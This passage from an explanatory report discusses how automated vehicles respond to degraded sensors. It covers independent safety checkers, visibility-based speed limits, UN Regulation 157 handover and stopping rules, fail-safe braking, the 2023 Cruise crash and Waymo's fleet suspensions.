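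The proof also assumes that engineers know how the vehicle moves, that disturbances stay within limits, and that some measurements, such as speed, remain correct. A road is harder than a runway because other vehicles keep moving after the car loses track of them, and stopping in a traffic lane may not be safe. The method also cannot return to normal driving after a fault, so a splash of mud would end the trip even if the wipers cleared it in two seconds.

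### Current designs

Waymo pairs its learned planner with a checker, which it described in December 2025 as a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories from its generative model. In August 2026, Waymo added that this layer is also AI-based, monitors every proposed trajectory, and is essential for driving without a human at scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, saying that even the best AI models "still hallucinate".

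An AI-based checker departs from the Simplex idea because engineers can't verify a neural network as they can a geometric rule. It may recognise dangers that no simple rule describes, but it may also share the planner's mistakes if both learned from similar data. When input is degraded, the checker's usefulness depends mostly on whether it builds its own account of the surroundings from the sensors. If it relies on the planner's objects and features, it can miss hazards that are absent from them, as SafetyNet can.

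NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs two complete systems in parallel. According to NVIDIA's product page, one is a safety-certified perception and planning system, and the other is an end-to-end system that runs the Alpamayo model. NVIDIA's announcement of the car says the end-to-end system does the core driving, while the classical one adds redundancy and "safety guardrails". NVIDIA also lists emergency braking and evasive steering among the software's features. In the CLA, the software offers what NVIDIA calls "Level 2++" driving, so a human still supervises.

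The fog and noise tests on Alpamayo R1 described earlier ran the planner alone, so they don't show how a car with both systems would behave. NVIDIA writes that the classical system provides redundancy in sensing as well as planning. It could pick up a vehicle that Alpamayo no longer detects, which a checker using Alpamayo's own output could not. But mud on a shared camera would still affect both systems.

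When the learned planner and the fallback layer disagree, the design must determine which one prevails. As with two disagreeing sensors, the choice is a tradeoff between phantom braking and missed objects. In SafetyNet, the rules override the learned planner, which made the driving more passive. In Perception Simplex, the checker can only brake for objects missing from the planner's list, so it rarely intervenes but doesn't correct bad plans around detected objects.

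Companies could measure how independent their checkers are by deleting a vehicle from the planner's scene model and recording whether the checker brakes, as Bansal and colleagues did in simulation. Covering a lens or filling a test hall with fog would be a harder test because it would also degrade the checker's input.

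## When should the vehicle slow down, hand over or stop, and can that cause harm?

Stopping is the simplest fallback, but it isn't always safe. Other drivers can run into a stopped car, and a row of stopped robotaxis can block an ambulance. Developers therefore give the vehicle milder responses to use first. The right one depends on how much the vehicle can still sense.

| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
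|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | Fog, rain or darkness shortens the view | Faster traffic closes in from behind |
| Restricted manoeuvres | Dirt covers one side or rear sensor | The car misses its exit or gets stuck behind an obstacle |
| Handover to a driver | The sensors are impaired but the windscreen is clear | The driver responds late or sees no better |
| Remote help | The car has slowed or stopped and needs a decision | Staff see the same bad images or are too busy |
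| Pulling over | The sensors still cover the roadside | The car hits something it can't detect |
| Stopping in lane | Too little sensing is left for steering | Another vehicle hits the car from behind |
| Suspending the fleet | One cause affects many cars at once | Passengers are stranded, and cars still need somewhere to stop |

### How fast is safe for a given visibility?

Solved for speed, the stopping-distance formula gives the highest speed from which a car can stop within the distance $d$ that its sensors cover:

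$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{(at)^2+2ad}-at$$

With 40 m of visibility, a delay $t$ of 0.5 s and braking $a$ of 6 m/s², the limit is $\sqrt{9+480}-3\approx 19.1$ m/s, or 69 km/h. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the limit drops to 16 m/s. The table gives the limits in km/h, assuming braking of 2 m/s² on snow.

| Sight distance | Dry road | Wet road | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 46 | 39 | 29 |
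| 40 m | 69 | 58 | 42 |
| 80 m | 101 | 84 | 61 |

Sight distance here means the distance at which the car reliably detects the hardest-to-see object it has to stop for, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes. If the car had to rely on lidar, the ranges of 14 to 19 m calculated earlier for heavy fog would allow speeds of 37 to 45 km/h on a dry road.

The car also has to detect that the road is wet. If it drives at the dry-road limit of 69 km/h on a wet road, it needs 55 m to stop, 15 m more than it can see. The formula also covers only stationary obstacles. If an oncoming car follows the same rule on a single-track road, each car must stop within half the sight distance, which lowers the dry-road limit from 69 to 46 km/h.

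Slowing down can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose fog cuts visibility on a motorway to 40 m. The automated car slows to 50 km/h while a human driver behind it is still doing 100 km/h. If that driver sees the car at 40 m and takes 1.5 s to react, the gap shrinks to 19 m, and the driver must brake at 5 m/s² to avoid a collision. If the automated car had stopped in its lane, the driver would hit it before touching the brakes. A car that slows gradually as the fog thickens, with its hazard lights on, gives the drivers behind more time than one that holds its speed and then stops.

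*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets minimum forward detection ranges for one type of Level 3 system according to its maximum speed. The system keeps a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and a UN treaty record lists 57 parties to it. Manufacturers must declare a range of at least 46 m for approval at 60 km/h and at least 150 m at 130 km/h. These ranges assume braking at 5 m/s² and, from 80 km/h upwards, allow a delay of about half a second before the car brakes.

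A car can't achieve these values in all conditions, so the regulation also requires the system to lower its maximum speed to match its actual detection range and braking. With a detection range of 150 m and 4 m/s² of braking, for example, the formula allows 118 km/h instead of 130. The system must also check its detection range continuously. In one example from the regulation, the system must, after starting, have detected an object at least as far away as the declared range. On an empty road in fog, there may be nothing that far away to detect, so this check can't always distinguish a clear view from a short one.

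### Restricting what the car may do

A car with mud on a rear sensor can often keep driving safely in its lane, but it may not be able to change lanes safely. When the system detects no vehicle behind, Regulation 157 requires it to assume that one is approaching in the target lane, at the edge of the system's rearward detection range. The assumed speed is 30 km/h above the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

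Suppose the car is doing 100 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, and the imaginary vehicle is doing 160 km/h. In an ordinary lane change, that vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 s into the manoeuvre, and the gap must stay at least as long as the distance the car covers in one second. The car's sensors therefore need to detect vehicles about 81 m behind it. If dirt shortens that range to 50 m, the car has to stay in its lane.

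This rule treats an unseen area as occupied, whereas an ordinary scene model may represent it as empty. Engineers could apply the same idea to blocked front or side sensors, but a car would hardly move if it assumed that every droplet on a sensor hid a pedestrian.

### How long does a driver need to take over?

A handover works only if the driver has time to look up, understand the scene and act. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 s, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 s to almost 20 s.

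Many of those tests put drivers under time pressure, but Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 26 drivers in a simulator take over when they felt ready. The median time was about 4.6 s for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 s for those who had been reading. The slowest took more than 25 s. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that after taking over, drivers needed about 35 to 40 s before their control of the car was stable again.

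At 69 km/h, the maximum speed for 40 m of visibility, a car travels 52 m in the 2.7 s the average driver needs to take over. Alerting that driver only when an obstacle appears is therefore too late, so the car has to give the alert when visibility drops.

How much a handover helps also depends on what degraded the input. If slush covers the front sensors, the driver may still see clearly through a clean windscreen. In dense fog, the driver may have no better view than the cameras, with the added disadvantage of having just been interrupted.

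With supervised assistance, such as Tesla's software, the driver formally has nothing to take over, because "the responsibility remains with the driver" (Regulation 171, EUR-Lex). In practice, a driver who has watched the system work without trouble for an hour may have stopped paying close attention, and an alert immediately before impact, as NHTSA described in the Tesla investigation, leaves less time than an average takeover takes.

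At Level 3, the driver may do other things, so the system has to give the driver time to take over. Regulation 157 calls the request to take over a transition demand. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. For unplanned events, which include bad weather and missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the system detects them. The system keeps driving in the meantime, though it may slow down. It has to intensify the warning within 4 s. If the driver doesn't respond, a minimal risk manoeuvre begins, normally no sooner than 10 s after the demand.

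At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m in the 10 s after the demand. It then needs another 163 m to stop at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal upper limit for this manoeuvre. Unless the car slows down earlier, it therefore takes 19 s and more than half a kilometre to stop after the demand. The system may start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, but a single sensor failure counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. The remaining sensors therefore have to be good enough for driving as well as braking.

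### How can a car stop safely when its sensors have failed?

Under Regulation 157, the minimal risk manoeuvre has to end in a standstill at the place that reduces the risk most in the circumstances, such as a hard shoulder. Systems approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. If the lane markings aren't visible, the car has to follow a path that takes account of traffic and the road layout. All of this requires sensing, but a sensing failure may be the reason for the manoeuvre.

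One solution is to choose the stopping path while the sensors still work. In *Fallback*, Duvallet describes a planner from Kodiak AI, a developer of self-driving trucks, that produces one path for normal driving and another that brings the truck to a controlled stop in a safe place. A health monitor continuously checks more than 1,000 components, from tyre pressure to sensor wiring. If it detects a major fault, such as a cut sensor cable, the controller switches to the stored stopping path without waiting for a new plan. The controller runs on its own safety computer, and each truck is designed to have two of these computers.

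Kodiak's engineers test this by deliberately causing faults in simulation and on a test track, including on curves and near objects. Duvallet gives no success rates. A stored path becomes outdated while the truck follows it. A truck that brakes at 2.5 m/s² from 25 m/s (90 km/h) takes 10 s and 125 m to stop, and the stored path doesn't account for a car that cuts in after three seconds. The truck therefore still needs a working reserve sensor that can trigger harder braking, such as a forward radar with its own power supply.

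A more extreme design handles the failure of all electronics at once, for example after a lightning strike. Beyerer, Doll and colleagues built a hydraulic brake that needs no electricity after the failure (*General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*). While the electronics still work, a small computer repeatedly calculates how hard the car should brake if they failed in the next quarter of a second, and sets a valve to match. It also sends a constant "alive" signal. If the signal stops, stored pressure flows through the valve and the car brakes at the preset strength until it stands still.

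Always braking as hard as possible would be simpler, and it is usually the safest choice on a dry city street at low speed. But it can cause a rear-end collision on a motorway, make the tyres slide on a wet road, or stop the car on the tracks near a railway crossing. As the car approaches a crossing, the adjustable valve has to move from a setting that stops the car before the tracks to one that stops it beyond them. If the electronics fail during this change, the car could still stop on the tracks. The researchers added a second valve that switches to a fixed setting, such as full braking, during such a change.

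In 70 test stops on a good surface, from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the results at a given speed and valve setting varied by less than 6 m. Beyerer and colleagues also tested how straight a car stays without active steering. They hadn't yet built the planned steering lock, so they held the steering in neutral by hand for 36 runs. After 80 m, the standard deviation of the car's sideways position was 0.77 m. A 1.8 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m of room on each side, so if the deviations follow a normal distribution, roughly a quarter of such stops would end partly outside the lane. They present the system as a last resort for failures that no other backup covers, and they haven't measured how much safety it adds in traffic.

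A car with some working electronics has better options than one with none. Separate computing protects it if the main computer fails, and a second braking channel lets it slow down if the first one fails. But the car still needs a working sensor to detect what is on the hard shoulder. If no sensor covers the shoulder, stopping gently in the current lane may be better than pulling over, despite the risk of being hit from behind.

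### What the new UN rules require

The UN forum adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving in June 2026, but it doesn't apply automatically. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country that has signed the underlying agreement is expected to start its own process to bring the rules into national law.

A parallel text, UN Regulation 185, lets countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026, although UN News had reported in June that the new rules would take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July. They have six months to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It fails only if more than a fifth of them object. The new framework does not cover supervised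 assistance, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the automotive security company Autocrypt, explains that the rules distinguish between systems that need a person to take over on request and systems that don't. If the person asked to take over doesn't respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the new term for the state in which a minimal risk manoeuvre ends.

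The rules specify when the vehicle must reach this condition but not how or where. According to a summary of proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. It can stop in the lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking space. A session report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* explains this approach, in which the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, likewise describes the draft as setting no single performance threshold.

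This flexibility makes sense because the safest place to stop depends on the road and the fault, but it also makes poor stops harder to count. In April, the engineering-standards body SAE argued in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that both types of system must aim to stop in a safe location. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), from the same month, points out that the draft didn't require manufacturers to report a completed stop in an unsafe place, or conflicts with other road users during the manoeuvre. A car that stopped just beyond a blind bend could therefore count as a success.

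Work on these gaps continues. In September, Britain listed open questions about how to define the condition, how to assess its risks and what the manufacturer must do afterwards, according to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed that the system should give up control gradually during a handover and take it back if the driver isn't controlling the car safely. They also proposed that the car should stop if too little time remains for a handover.

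### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, and its technical report appeared in January 2024 with a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's legs, but the software didn't recognise or track them as part of a person.

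The car was right to stop at first, but it then pulled over without detecting that a person was underneath it, which caused further harm. The result resembled that of a blocked sensor, although bad weather and dirty lenses played no part. Pulling over is usually considered safer than stopping in the lane because it clears the road, but that is true only if the car detects what is around and beneath it.

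Under Regulation 157, a car that has completed a minimal risk manoeuvre must not move off again without manual input. A robotaxi has no driver to provide it, so an equivalent rule would leave the car blocking the lane until staff had checked the scene. That delay is worth accepting after a collision with a person but may not be after contact with a traffic cone, so the car still has to classify the impact correctly or treat every unclear one as serious.

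California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company stopped driverless operations across the United States two days later. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

### When a whole fleet stops

Remote help can prevent some unnecessary stops. A British paper from October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes four kinds: disabling the driving system, observing the fleet, giving a car information while it drives itself, and driving it remotely. Someone who sees the road only through a muddy camera can't tell the car much about what the mud hides, so remote help works better when a situation is confusing than when sensors have failed.

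On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that some cars had to wait for an answer.

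Suppose 100 cars each ask for help after every two minutes of driving, and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Forty moving cars generate 20 requests a minute, so at any time the other 60 are stopped, each for about three minutes. The same staff could keep up with 40 cars or fewer.

The power cut put all the cars in the same unusual situation and overloaded the staff they shared, much as one load of slush can disable two sensors. Nothing suggests that it degraded the cars' sensing. More staff would help, but Waymo said it would also give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

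Five days later, Waymo suspended its service in the San Francisco Bay Area as a precaution after a flash-flood warning, not because sensors had failed. Flooding is hard to judge even with clean sensors, because cameras and lidar detect the surface of the water and not its depth. An operator can use weather warnings and road closures to withdraw cars before they reach a flooded underpass.

When an operator suspends service, some cars are still on the road. If the operator orders hundreds of them to stop at once, they may block streets emergency services need, so it is better to send them to parking places in stages while their sensors still work well enough for driving. That plan fails if the cars need remote confirmation along the way and nobody is free to give it. Britain's October paper suggests that future UN rules could cover what a car must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive.
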